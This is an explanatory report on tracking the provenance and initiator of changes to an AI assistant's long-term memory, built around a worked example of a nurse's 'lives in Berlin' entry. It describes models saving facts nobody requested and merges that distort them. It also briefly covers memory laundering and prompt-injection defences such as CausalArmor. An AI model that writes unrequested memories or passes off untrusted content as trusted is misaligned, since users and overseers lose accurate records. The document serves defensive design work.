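The scheme is least reliable when a field is empty. In the forum thread *How to use context*, users check which fields are filled in to work out whether a person or an automation switched on a light. A user ID means someone used the dashboard, and a parent ID without a user ID means an automation did it. If both are empty, they conclude that someone pressed a physical switch. But *Setting a boolean based on context.user_id* reports an empty user ID after a fan was turned on through an Amazon Echo speaker. In *Using context*, another user reports that a scheduling add-on pressed a button without leaving a parent ID, so the log didn't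 show where the press came from. If a scheduler left both fields empty, the forum's rule would wrongly attribute the change to someone pressing a physical switch.

These are individual reports, but they fit the documented behavior: the user ID is present only if the software has it, and some triggers create no context. An empty field can mean "nobody", "not known" or "not recorded", so a memory record should use a different value for each.

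In OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, an agent can send a prompt to another session. The receiving session stores the prompt in the role "user", which OpenClaw keeps for compatibility with model providers, so a later reader could easily mistake it for something a person typed. The code change *fix: preserve inter-session input provenance* added the tag "inter_session" to these messages, along with fields that can hold the sending session, channel and tool. The software adds the tag when it saves the message. When it later prepares the conversation for the model, it also puts a short marker before the text so that the model can distinguish the prompt from a user's instruction.

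A memory log needs this kind of tag to link writes to the messages that requested them. Without it, if one agent asked another to save something, the log would show a request from the user.

SurrealDB, a database company, labels memories by the process that created them, and its *Traces and memory evolution* lists three of these labels. "Reflect" marks facts that the software adds while answering a question. "Elaboration" marks links between previously unconnected facts, which usually come from a background sweep. "Consolidation" marks observations that a job builds up over time. A consolidation job can run on a schedule or at someone's request, so the label alone does not show whether the system or the user started the change. If the nurse pressed a button marked "tidy my memory", the resulting observations would have the same label as those from the nightly job.

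The same software also keeps a *decision trace* whenever it reconciles new information with what it already holds. The trace includes who acted, anyone they acted for, and the session scope in which the write ran. This design comes closest, of those here, to recording both the executor and the person behind it at the moment of the write. However, SurrealDB gives no measurements of how often developers fill in these fields or how often they do so correctly.

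### Fields that would separate the cases

Four additions to Anthropic's record would be enough to assign most writes to a class.

- *Trigger*: what set off the activity in which the write happened. The value is a direct edit, a chat message, a manual command to run a job, a schedule, a rule or "unknown".
- *Requesting message*: the ID of the message that asked for this particular write. If there is no ID, the field contains "none found" or "not checked".
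- *Rule or job ID*: the rule that applied, or the particular run of a job.
- *Acting for*: the user of the app on whose behalf the software made the change.

Knowing what triggered a write is enough to classify it, unless the trigger was a chat message. In that case, the write is user-triggered if a person's message asked for it and model-initiated if none did. If nobody checked for a request, the write stays unclassified, which is better than guessing.

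The application can fill in the trigger and the job ID automatically, and "acting for" too if the user is logged in. The requesting message is harder to fill in, because the application has to work out what the user meant. A "Remember this" button removes the doubt, but most people will type their request instead. "Keep in mind that I'm moving to Berlin" may be a request to save the fact permanently, or only to consider it while comparing some contracts.

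One solution is to have the model give the ID of the message it treated as a request. The application can then check that the message exists, that it came before the write, and that a person sent it rather than a web page or another agent. It cannot check whether the message contains a request, so the record should mark this part as the model's judgement. The ID is still much more useful than a bare "yes" because anyone can open the message and see, for example, that "I'm moving to Berlin" contains no request.

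The rule ID also helps when a change in settings triggers other changes, such as the deletions that follow when a ChatGPT user turns off chat-history reference. Each deletion could carry the rule's ID and, as in Home Assistant, a link to the settings change that triggered it. The user would then see that she made one decision and that the deletions followed automatically.

### The Berlin entries with the added fields

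Suppose the nurse's assistant runs on Managed Agents, and its developer has set up the nightly merge as a scheduled agent that edits the files directly. The agent then merges the two entries in two writes, rewriting one and deleting the other. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the nurse had made her correction in the chat instead of in settings.

| Write | Operation | Actor in the present record | Trigger | Requesting message | Rule or job ID |
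|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lives in Berlin" appears | Created | Session (rental chat) | Chat message | None found | – |
| "Lives in Berlin" becomes "nurse in Berlin" | Modified | Session (nightly job) | Schedule | None found | Merge run 1 |
| "Works as a nurse" disappears | Deleted | Session (nightly job) | Schedule | None found | Merge run 1 |
| She corrects the entry in settings | Modified | The app's API key | Direct edit | – | – |
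| Alternative: she asks for the correction in chat | Modified | Session (later chat) | Chat message | Her request | – |

The "Acting for" column would contain the nurse's ID in every row, since all the entries are hers. It becomes informative when someone else makes a change, such as an organisation's owner deleting a member's memories.

In the present record, the actor is a session in four of the five rows, and those rows include all three classes. In the fifth, the nurse's own edit in settings, the actor is an API key that belongs to the app. A developer who assumed that "session" means the model and "API key" means the system would get four of the five rows wrong.

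The software can also use the run ID to undo the whole merge, because both of the merge's writes have the same one. This would keep the correction she made in settings, which has no run ID. The writes' shared session ID would work too for a simple job, but a larger job may use several sessions, and one session may include several unrelated jobs.

Anthropic's dreaming jobs already have most of what this field needs. According to Anthropic, each dream has an ID and a record of its inputs, its instructions and the session that ran it. The version history of the original entries stays with the old store and doesn't move to the new one, so the job record is the link between the two stores. Tracing an entry through many such merges is a separate problem.

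### Keeping people's notes and the model's notes apart

A simpler way to preserve authorship is to store a person's text and a model's text separately. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, does this. People write lasting instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes on patterns, corrections and preferences in what Anthropic calls auto memory. According to the guide, the separation matters because a convention that a project's maintainers approved should outrank something an agent inferred while working, and a reader may not be able to tell the two apart in a shared file.

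Separate files have some advantages over a log. Anyone who opens them can see who wrote what without looking up an ID, even after somebody copies the files to another system. The application can also enforce the separation. On Managed Agents, a developer can attach one store that the agent may only read and another that it may also change, and the file system rejects any write to the first. If the nurse's own entries were in the read-only store, an agent running the nightly merge could not overwrite her correction.

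But a note's location only shows who was supposed to write there, and others may have done so too. A person can edit the model's notes. If the nurse says "remember that I work in Potsdam", the model may add this to its own notes, next to facts it saved without being asked. An entry that combines her words with the model's doesn't properly belong in either the user's notes or the model's.

The read-only store also prevents the agent from correcting the nurse's own entries when she asks it to in chat. The application would have to show her the proposed text and save it once she agrees. That extra step seems worth it for text she wrote deliberately. Separate storage is a good first measure for a small project, but it cannot replace the log, because it doesn't show whether a note was requested.

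### What a log can explain

The actor field alone shows who executed a write, but not why it happened, which is what the nurse wants to know. A fuller log often contains what people want to know when they ask "why". If the nurse asks why her entry changed overnight, "a scheduled merge combined these two entries" is a good answer. If she asks why the assistant saved her address, a link to the message in which she requested it will usually settle the matter. Home Assistant's contexts, which also record events, connect the living-room light with Paulus coming home.

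The unrequested save of "lives in Berlin" is different because the log would not show what led the model to make it. The log would show that the model saved the entry while answering a message about rental contracts and that nobody had asked for it. Her remark may have been enough, but the developer's general instruction to keep notes up to date or an entry already in memory, or both, may also have contributed. These may all be in the session's history, but they did not necessarily affect what the model did. To find out, an engineer has to run the model again without one of them, which requires a record of the model's exact input when it made the write.

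## Tracking origin through summaries and merged memories

A complete log shows that a nightly job merged "lives in Berlin" and "works as a nurse" into "nurse in Berlin". To find out where "Berlin" came from, someone has to trace it back to the write that created the first entry, and from there to the chat about rental contracts. After a year of nightly jobs, there could be hundreds of steps to trace. A label on the first write helps only if every later summary, merge and rewrite copies it.

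Software can drop such a label by accident. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of deploying a memory system for agents, describes a step that merged similar lessons and rebuilt each merged lesson's metadata from a fixed list of fields. The step dropped any field not on the list without warning, including a tag that recorded how the text had been generated, which another team relied on. The developers now require merges to keep this information and test for it automatically. An initiator field would need the same protection, because a merge step written before the field existed could erase it.

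Other systems discard origins by design. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares the memory system it is named after with ten others. By their account, Mem0 replaces outdated facts without keeping their history, Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them, and Mastra's memory deletes superseded observations when it rewrites its log. Zep keeps contradicted facts but marks them as no longer valid. Zhu and Wu work for the company behind Agent Zero Memory, so the comparison isn't neutral.

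### Lineage as a graph

An entry's *lineage* is the set of links back to the earlier items it came from. These links form a graph because a merge has several inputs and one chat can feed several entries. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on erasing agent memories completely, defines terms for describing this graph. A *source* object is something the agent received, such as a user message, a tool result or part of a document. A *derived* object is something the agent wrote from other objects, such as a summary, an extracted fact or a merged profile entry. The objects the agent used to write it are its *parents*. Parents are always older than the objects derived from them, so the graph has no loops. An object's *ancestors* are its parents, their parents and so on. Its *closure* is the object itself plus everything derived from it, directly or indirectly.

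In the paper's example, Alice tells her agent a new door code on Monday. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact, "Alice has a new door code". On Tuesday it uses the summary to write a weekly profile. The closure of Alice's message contains the message, the summary, the fact and the profile. If the code turns out to be wrong, these are the objects to check.

Both the summary and the fact have all of Monday's messages as parents. If Alice had also mentioned a dentist's appointment that day, the fact about the door code would count as a descendant of that message too. This kind of parent link means that the model had the text in its input when it wrote the new object, whether or not it used the text.

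*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, recommends distinguishing between raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories in memory. The nurse's message "I'm moving to Berlin" is a raw observation. "Is moving to Berlin" would have been an extracted fact. "Lives in Berlin" goes beyond what she said, so it is better called an inferred memory, even though it looks just like a fact. "Nurse in Berlin" is a revised memory.

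These four kinds show how far a text is from something a person said or a tool returned. They cannot replace the three classes of initiator, because her own correction in settings is also a revised memory. Wang and colleagues want every write to carry several details, including the "authoring agent", but that is an actor field and has the limits already described.

The survey usefully distinguishes *derivation* from *support*. An item derives from another if it was made by transforming that item's content, and it has support if that item gives good reason to believe it. For example, the memory "Nurse in Berlin" derives from two entries, but neither supports the suggestion that the nurse works in Berlin. A lineage graph can therefore be complete and correct even when the memory it traces is false.

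In their survey, Wang and colleagues also separate links by how they were made. An *instrumented* link is recorded by the software as it runs, for example when the nightly job reads a particular entry. An *inferred* link is a later judgment by a person or model. A *declared* link is the agent's own statement, such as a citation it attaches to a memory, and they treat this kind as the weakest. A graph that mixes the three should label each link's type, since a reader who sees only arrows will trust them all equally.

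### What a merged entry inherits

Computer security has a standard rule for combining labels, called *information-flow control*. The software labels each piece of data and works out a label for every result from the labels of its inputs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), which applies the method to agents' memory among other things, traces it to work by Denning in 1976. The labels form a *lattice*: an ordered set in which any two labels have a combined label, the *join*, that is the least restrictive one covering both. When the labels are simply lists of sources, the join is the union of the lists:

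{rental chat} ∪ {job chat} = {rental chat, job chat}

So "nurse in Berlin" keeps both sources. If a later job merges it with something from an email, the result keeps all three.

A summary must carry the strictest confidentiality label and the lowest trust label among its sources. If even one source is confidential, the summary may reveal its contents, and if one is unreliable, the summary may repeat its errors. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep state between requests, uses both rules. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same idea to personal records. When an agent summarises several records, the system stores the summary as a derived record that inherits their authorisation labels.

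These rules matter for memory because rewriting can make doubtful text look trustworthy. If the assistant saves a short, neutral summary of a web page in its own words, the summary no longer looks like web content. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that a consolidated memory should never have more authority than its sources had. Under this rule, if the page could not authorise a payment, neither could a memory derived from it, however many times the content had been summarised.

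*SPA* also covers a case that a list of content sources would miss. Suppose the landlord emails that the Berlin lease has fallen through, and the assistant therefore deletes "lives in Berlin". The email caused the deletion, but no entry derives from it because none of its text enters memory. In *SPA*, a step that runs only if some data meets a condition inherits the restrictions on that data, even if the step copies none of it. Of the combination rules here, this comes closest to recording what triggered a write as well as what went into it.

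The rule works well for content sources but badly for initiators. Suppose the nurse had asked the assistant to save her occupation, the model had saved Berlin unprompted, and a schedule had started the merge. If "nurse in Berlin" inherited the initiators of its parents, its label would be "user, model, schedule", which doesn't show which of them started which write. Each of the three writes had one initiator, so it is better for the graph to keep that initiator with the write and pass down only the content labels. A reader can then see that a schedule started the merge, and follow the links to learn that the nurse asked the assistant to save her occupation.

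### When every entry is "mixed"

Under the inheritance rule, labels can only accumulate. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the result label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up labeled "everything" and the labels become useless.

A memory job can reach this point in a single run. If it reads 60 entries at once and rewrites them all, a cautious application has to give every new entry the labels of all 60, because it can't determine which ones the model used for which sentence. The nurse's entry about Berlin would then list the entry about her shoe size among its sources.

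Even with careful merges of a few entries at a time, a single label for who wrote or requested the text soon stops being informative. In the audits of donated ChatGPT histories, about 4% of saved memories followed an explicit request. If a job combined such memories at random, a merged entry built from 17 of them would have about a 50% chance of including at least one the user had requested, and an entry built from 50 would have about an 87% chance. Nearly all merged entries with requested material would also contain unrequested material, so their label would be "mixed".

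Giving merged text a single origin mark would undermine the rule that a job must ask before it changes text the user wrote. If everything made from the user's text carries her mark, the job will soon have to ask about most of memory, and she will start approving changes without reading them. If merged text takes the weaker mark instead, a correction she wrote loses its protection the first time the job merges it with something a model wrote.

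One remedy is to pass on only the labels of inputs that the model used. *Sightline* (2026) tests this on agents' tool calls, using a method that estimates which inputs influenced a model's output. It defines *label creep* as the labels that cautious merging attaches from inputs that did not flow into the call. With an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the method removed 50% of the label creep at a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. These rates may not hold for a job that rewrites a whole memory store.

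*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) includes an estimate of influence in its graph of memory entries. Each entry lists its parents, with a weight for each meant to show how much that parent influenced the text. The weights can come from a second model's judgement or from the writing model's attention, an internal measure of which parts of its input it drew on. An entry inherits an "untrusted" label from a parent only if that parent's weight is above a threshold.

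The threshold has to suit the length of the chain. In a schedule that Ouyang and Hou use for simulation, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the fifth has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label would remain through four rewrites and disappear at the fifth, so the entry would look clean even though its content came from an untrusted page. With a very low threshold, the labels pile up again.

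### Labels on single claims

Much of the trouble comes from putting one label on an entry that contains several claims. For example, "Nurse in Berlin" can be read as three claims. The table is still based on the assumption that the nurse asked the assistant to save her occupation.

| Claim | Content source | Who started the write that introduced it | Do her words support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a nurse | Earlier chat | The user | Yes |
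| She lives in Berlin | Rental chat | The model | Only that she is moving there |
| She works in Berlin | Both chats, combined in the merge | The schedule | No |

A label on the whole entry would list both chats and all three initiators. With separate labels, a reader can see which claim to doubt and which step introduced it, and the nightly job can rewrite the claim about her workplace without changing the occupation she asked the assistant to save.

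*AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, computes such labels when it writes to memory. It divides a conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memories and identifies the segments that support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label that still leaves the memory valid. If several labels would each be enough and none is stricter than another, it keeps them as alternatives instead of combining them into one worst-case label.

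*LMLineage* (2026) labels sentences with the percentage attributed to each source. In a recorded session of an OpenClaw agent, it attributes one sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. In a demonstration, a user asks an agent to summarise the day's session into memory, and the display shows that several sentences in the draft come from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The agent receives these instructions every time anyway, so the user can delete those sentences and keep the facts that came from her. But a percentage does not show which words came from which source. Labelling "nurse in Berlin" as "half rental chat, half job chat" would be accurate but would still hide the mistake.

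Finer labels take more work and are harder to get right. Usually a model has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the choice of unit among the open problems, because a language model takes in its context as one stream of text that may combine several sources.

The most developed memory system built from single claims is MemIR, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. They use "provenance-role collapse" to describe what happens when an assistant stores everything as uniform text. The assistant may merge statements that have different origins or roles, or treat several mentions of one thing as several things. For example, when asked how many screenplays a character called Joanna has written, it may count the same screenplay more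 than once because it came up at different stages.

MemIR separately stores *spans*, which hold the exact words of the conversation, *cues*, which hold names, times and topics for searching, and *claims*, which hold statements of fact. The system treats only claims as true. Every claim and cue must link to at least one span. When a search finds a span or cue, the system uses it only through its linked claims and discards it if it has none. In one example, a conversation contains a plan for 3 PM and a later change to 4 PM. The system answers with the 4 PM claim and keeps the 3 PM claim as history.

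Jin and colleagues measured how well a model answers questions with this memory. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about 20 very long dialogues, MemIR averaged 48.26 out of 100, and the best of five other systems averaged 40.68. The gain was larger on questions whose correct answer is that the information is missing (37.5 against 25.0) and on questions that require resolving contradictions (32.3 against 20.6). The results were closer on LoCoMo, a test with 1,540 questions about ten long dialogues between invented characters. With GPT-4.1-mini and a model judging the answers, MemIR led on questions about time but scored below four other systems on questions that require combining several facts.

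These scores show that keeping evidence and claims apart helps an assistant answer questions, but they don't measure how often the links are right. MemIR requires each claim to have a supporting span, but a model writes the claim, and the span may not prove it. For example, the claim "Works in Berlin" could meet this requirement with links to both of the nurse's chats.

### Does the history support the memory?

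In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) test this question directly. They took 400 unedited memory writes, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem-Medium, another test set of long conversations. Each memory came with the passages that the writing model had cited for it. They broke each memory into the claims and relations that must all hold for it to be true. For instance, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job, and the job being the reason for the move.

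Two runs of a model then independently judged each memory twice, once with only its citations and once with those plus up to 12 further passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation. The search excluded everything said after the memory was written, and earlier memories did not count as evidence. A third run settled disagreements without knowing which run had given which answer. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the results 96% of the time.

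The citations alone were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51% of the HaluMem ones. A keyword search of the wider history found the missing support in about 60% of these cases, so an application that deleted every memory with inadequate citations would lose many accurate ones. The search left 17% to 21% of all memories without support, though it may have missed relevant passages.

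This finding is about support, not lineage, since a passage that backs up a memory need not be the one the model used when writing it. Still, it shows why neither kind of link is enough alone. The application's record of what the model read is too broad, and the model's own citations are often incomplete.

One of the memories reads "Tim has been learning to play the violin for about four months". In the conversation, Tim says he is learning the violin, and elsewhere that he has been playing the *piano* for about four months. When they saw only the citations, the judges found the memory supported. The wider history showed that the writing model had attached the four months to the wrong instrument. Each part of the memory had a real source, as "nurse" and "Berlin" did.

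Merged statements of this kind are hard for automatic checkers to catch. Liu and Zhao tested three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, as checkers that decide which memories to admit. Given only the citations, the models admitted between 67% and 85% of the unsupported memories. Adding the wider history helped them keep accurate memories with incomplete citations, but two of the three then admitted more unsupported ones. In a separate experiment, the Qwen model accepted false combinations 88% of the time when the history contained their plausible ingredients, and 10% when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those ingredients. A checker that found both "nurse" and "Berlin" in the chats would probably approve the merge.

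Errors also build up as jobs rewrite memories. Liu and Zhao tracked memories through repeated rounds of extraction and merging, and counted changes to when something happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or done. With Gemma as the writer, timing errors rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round, and errors about whether something had happened rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so the figures do not isolate the effect of rewriting. But they measure the kind of change that turned "moving to Berlin" into "lives in Berlin". They are a strong reason to keep a link to the original words, so that a later job can reread them instead of relying only on the last summary.

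### Following the graph to a faulty step

When a memory is wrong, its lineage should help an engineer find the step that caused the error. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can do this. They added tracing code to four memory systems, including Mem0, so that each run produced a graph of *operations* and *variables*. Operations are steps such as extracting, updating and retrieving, and variables are the text they read and write, such as messages, memories and prompts. The links show which operation produced each piece of text and which operations used it later.

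They ran the systems on public test conversations and selected 160 wrong answers that were the system's fault. For each, human annotators marked the earliest operation that was faulty and decisive, meaning that the answer would have been right if this operation had been correct and everything after it had worked ideally. Nobody reran the systems to confirm this. MemTrace tries to find the same operation. It starts from the messages most relevant to the question and its correct answer, checks the operations that used them, and follows the information forward until it finds an error.

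With GPT-5.4 doing the tracing, the graph method named the right operation in 38% of cases, against 19% when the same model was given a flat log. A variant that drops the links and lets the model search descriptions of the operations reached 46% while processing about a sixth as much text, so a graph is not always the better tool. The graph was most useful for Mem0, where more of the errors arise while the system writes and updates memory. There it found the right operation in 59% of cases, against 55% for the search variant and 5% for the flat log. For EverMemOS, where errors cluster in retrieval and answering, it found the right operation in only 7.5% of cases.

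These rates are low for a tool meant to assign blame, but imperfect tracing can still help with repair. Deng and colleagues used the tracing results to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite automatically, and Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.08% to 66.70% over three rounds. When they ran the rewriting without the tracing, the score fell to 44.73%.

The method starts from the correct answer, which a developer of a live product seldom has. A user's correction can supply it. When the nurse corrects her workplace to Potsdam, the engineer knows what the assistant got wrong and what it should have said.

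The traces also showed that Mem0's updates sometimes change a memory's timestamp but not its text. Anyone using that timestamp to find the original chat would search the wrong dates. A link to the source message would avoid this problem.

### The missing initiator

None of the three studies records who initiated a change to memory. MemIR stores evidence, cues and claims. Liu and Zhao compare a memory with its citations and the earlier conversation. MemTrace describes each operation by its name, category, inputs and outputs. Its graph can therefore show that an extraction step wrote "lives in Berlin", but it has no field for whether anyone asked for that to be saved.

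The omission makes sense in the settings they studied. MemIR extracts claims from every page of a conversation and Mem0 from every pair of messages, whether or not anyone wants something saved. Under this report's definitions, a fixed rule starts all those writes, so an initiator field would always have the same value. In ChatGPT and Claude, the value can vary because the same memory can contain entries that a user requested, a model chose to save or a job assembled.

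Two of the other designs come closer. Zhu and Wu label every item with an origin (SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE or MANUAL) and a pointer to the evidence. Judging by the names, MANUAL would identify what a person entered, but DIALOGUE could cover both a request and a passing remark. Ouyang and Hou record a *writer*, which can be the user, an agent, a tool or an outside source. In their model of an agent, the application writes an entry when the user asks for it, and the agent writes one when it decides something is worth keeping. If the application records the user as the writer of requested entries, the field separates user-triggered from model-initiated changes. It still would not separate a nightly merge from a note the model chose to save, because both would name the agent as the writer.

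Better evidence links would not close this gap, because a request to save a fact is usually poor evidence for the fact itself. Suppose the nurse writes "I'm moving to Berlin", asks two questions about deposits and then adds "please save that". A system like MemIR should link the memory to the first message, which contains the fact. The last message doesn't contain it, so a tool that keeps only supporting evidence would leave that message out, and the memory would look as if nobody had asked for it. The graph therefore needs a link to the requesting message too, like the one proposed for the log. Later merges should keep that link on the original write and not copy it to the merged entry, since she asked the assistant to save her move to Berlin, not the combined "nurse in Berlin".

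## Testing which input caused a change

A lineage graph does not show which parts of the model's input affected a write. When the model saved "lives in Berlin", its input contained the nurse's remark, the rental contracts and a description of the memory tool. If it also contained a standing instruction from the developer to save useful facts, an engineer could know where each part came from and still not know whether the model would have saved the entry without that instruction.

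Some text has no effect on an agent's action only because other text was enough to determine it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a user asking an email agent to send a contract to Alice. The agent's input contains the right address from a trusted directory, but also an outdated memory and an untrusted note that name other recipients. The agent may well choose the right address, and an origin label would list all three sources. But if the directory lookup fails, the outdated memory could determine who gets the contract.

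### Running the model again with one input removed

A *counterfactual test* investigates this by experiment. To find out whether the standing instruction caused the Berlin entry, an engineer would:

1. restore the model's exact input from just before the write, with the same model version and settings;
2. run the model many times on this input and count how often it saves the entry;
3. take out the standing instruction, leave everything else unchanged and run the model as many times again;
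4. compare the two rates.

Repeated runs are necessary because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a defence for agents described below, set the randomness to zero. That method needs fewer runs, but it reduces the result to yes or no, so an entry the model saves 60% of the time looks the same as one it saves 92% of the time.

The engineer also has to decide which writes count as the same. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a repeated tool call if the tool and its arguments match, and has a second model judge calls whose arguments differ. For memory, "lives in Berlin" and "resident of Berlin" can count as the same write. "Is moving to Berlin" should also count if the question is why the model saved anything about Berlin, but not if the question is why it recorded Berlin as a current home.

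Keeping the agent's past actions fixed during a rerun, as He and colleagues do, stops small differences from accumulating and obscuring the effect of the change. But a past reply can repeat the text the engineer wants to remove. If the assistant had answered "Good luck with the move to Berlin", deleting the nurse's remark would leave the fact in the conversation. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, had this problem when removing malicious instructions from an agent's input. Attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time on average when they also blanked the agent's later reasoning, and 1.75% when they left it in.

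Replacing an input tests something different from deleting it. If the engineer changes the remark to "I'm moving to Hamburg", the model will probably save "lives in Hamburg". That would show that the city came from the remark, and that the decision to save a city did not depend on which one it was. Deleting the remark tests whether the model would have saved a home city without it.

### An example with two causes

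Suppose the engineer tests all four combinations of the remark and the standing instruction and gets these rates, which are invented for this example. The rates without the remark are above zero because the contracts contain Berlin addresses.

| Remark about moving | Standing instruction | How often the model saves "lives in Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.92 |
| Present | Removed | 0.10 |
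| Removed | Present | 0.03 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.01 |

Removing either input almost eliminates the write, so both are causes. At most 0.10/0.92, or 11%, of the entries that the model saves with both inputs would also have appeared without the instruction. The chance that the instruction was necessary for this particular entry is therefore at least 89%.

The two drops are no use as shares of the credit, because they come to 0.82 and 0.89, which together exceed the write rate itself. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, produces shares that add up. It considers every order in which the inputs could arrive, notes how much each one raises the rate on arrival, and takes the average. With two inputs there are two orders:

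Remark: ½ × [(0.10 − 0.01) + (0.92 − 0.03)] = 0.49

Instruction: ½ × [(0.03 − 0.01) + (0.92 − 0.10)] = 0.42

Together they make 0.91, the whole rise from 0.01 to 0.92.

These shares don't show how little each input does alone. By itself, the remark adds 0.09 and the instruction adds 0.02. The other 0.80 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The 0.07 gap between the shares therefore comes entirely from the difference between 0.10 and 0.03, the rates with only one input. In 20 runs each, that is about two writes against one or none, so the ranking could easily reverse. Even 100 runs per combination would barely settle it.

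Testing one entry this way takes 400 runs. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT accounts with any saved memories had about 32 each, so testing a whole account would take more than 12,000 runs. The method is therefore better suited to checking a disputed entry than to routine record-keeping.

### Why the larger share does not identify the initiator

The nurse's remark has the larger share, but this doesn't mean she started the write. She mentioned the move to get advice about contracts, and the test measures the effect of her words regardless of her intent. If she had written "I'm moving to Berlin, but don't save that" and the model had saved it anyway, her message could still get a large share.

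The shares also depend on which inputs the engineer includes. Suppose she adds the description of the memory tool, without which the model cannot write to memory. The three Shapley values are then 0.33 for the tool description, 0.31 for the remark and 0.28 for the instruction. The nurse's share has fallen by more than a third, although the conversation is the same. The largest share now belongs to documentation that nobody would call the initiator.

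Including the tool description is reasonable. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a study of models' internal states, the start of a tool call combines information from the wording of the request, the content of the task, the tool definitions and the templates for calling tools.

The calculation omits the model because without it there is no output. An engineer could substitute another model, and if that one rarely saved the entry, the first model's training would also count as a cause of the write. But that training is equally a cause when the model saves an entry in response to "remember this", so being a cause in this sense can't be what makes a write model-initiated.

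### Joint causes, backup causes and what counts as normal

*Actual causation* concerns what caused a particular event, as distinct from what tends to cause events of that kind. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* defines it using *structural equations*, which specify how each variable's value depends on the others. Their definition has since gone through several revisions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) lists three versions and uses the newest, from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), because it is the simplest to state.

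Roughly, an event that happened is a cause if, with certain other facts kept as they actually were, the outcome would not have occurred without it. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. In a run where the model saves "lives in Berlin" only if it has both the remark and the instruction, each meets this definition. They are *joint causes*, and the definition gives no way to rank them.

The clause about other facts handles *backup causes*. Suppose the application has a rule that extracts the user's home city at the end of each chat, unless memory already contains one. If the model had not saved Berlin, the rule would have. An engineer who removes the standing instruction will still find the entry in memory, and may conclude that the instruction made no difference. Under Halpern's definition, she can hold fixed the fact that the rule wrote nothing in the actual run. Removing the instruction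 then leaves memory without the entry, so the instruction was a cause. She needs the log to establish that the rule wrote nothing in that run.

Suppose instead that the nurse mentioned the move twice and either mention would have been enough to produce the change. Removing one mention makes no difference, whatever else stays fixed, so by this definition only the two together form a cause. A test that removes one input at a time would miss both.

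Liao and colleagues designed their experiments with this problem in mind. They divided the context of each of 450 tasks into eight pieces and scored all 256 combinations. In 2.4% of comparisons, a model acted correctly with the full context, incorrectly when one piece of valid evidence was removed, and correctly again when the unauthorised competing text was also removed. In those cases, the competing text seemed harmless only while the valid evidence was present.

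People also tend to name whatever was unusual as the cause. After a house fire they blame the faulty wiring and not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. Within a single chat, the standing instruction is always present, like the oxygen, so the nurse's remark stands out as the cause. But suppose the developer added the instruction on Monday, after months in which similar remarks had no effect. An engineer comparing the weeks before and after would then reasonably name the instruction as the cause, because it is what changed.

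Each judgement is correct for its purpose. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that judgements of actual causation are subjective in this way, because they depend on how someone chooses to model the situation. Halpern and Pearl likewise treat every causal claim as relative to a model.

### A rule about commands

The division into user-triggered, system-triggered and model-initiated changes does not sort writes by their causes. A person's message, the developer's text and the model's training all help cause nearly every write in a chat, and a nightly merge has its schedule as a further cause.

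A critic could also object that the label "model-initiated" overlooks the developer's responsibility, since in the example the developer's instruction raised the chance of a write from 10% to 92%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, accounts for the developer's role by separating writes that carry out an explicit instruction, writes that apply a standing policy in the system prompt, and writes the agent makes when it condenses its history. Saving "Lives in Berlin" would fall into the second category.

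The reply is that the classes depend on a rule about commands, and such a rule can be useful without covering every cause. Anyone can read a message and see whether the user asked for an entry, without 400 reruns, and the answer stays the same when an engineer adds the tool description to her list of inputs. The rule also matches what users can control. The nurse can choose not to give a memory command, but she can hardly get advice about moving to Berlin without mentioning Berlin.

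But the criticism about the developer is fair, and a log can address it by recording which version of the standing instruction was in effect at each write. An engineer could then see that a surge in unrequested entries began when the instruction changed, and the nurse could still see that she had not asked for hers.

The test alone is not a reliable basis for the classes, because changes the user requested and changes nobody requested could produce similar rates. An explicit command should work with or without the standing instruction, at rates of perhaps 0.99 and 0.97, while a passing remark should need the instruction. But if training has made a model save things readily, it might store passing remarks at the same high rates even without the instruction.

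### Attributing text and tool calls to parts of the input

Researchers have automated counterfactual tests for other kinds of output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) finds the sentences in a model's input that led it to make a statement. It removes random sets of sentences, measures how likely the model is to produce the original statement each time, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight. In one example with 98 sentences, it needed 32 reruns, compared with 98 for removing the sentences one at a time.

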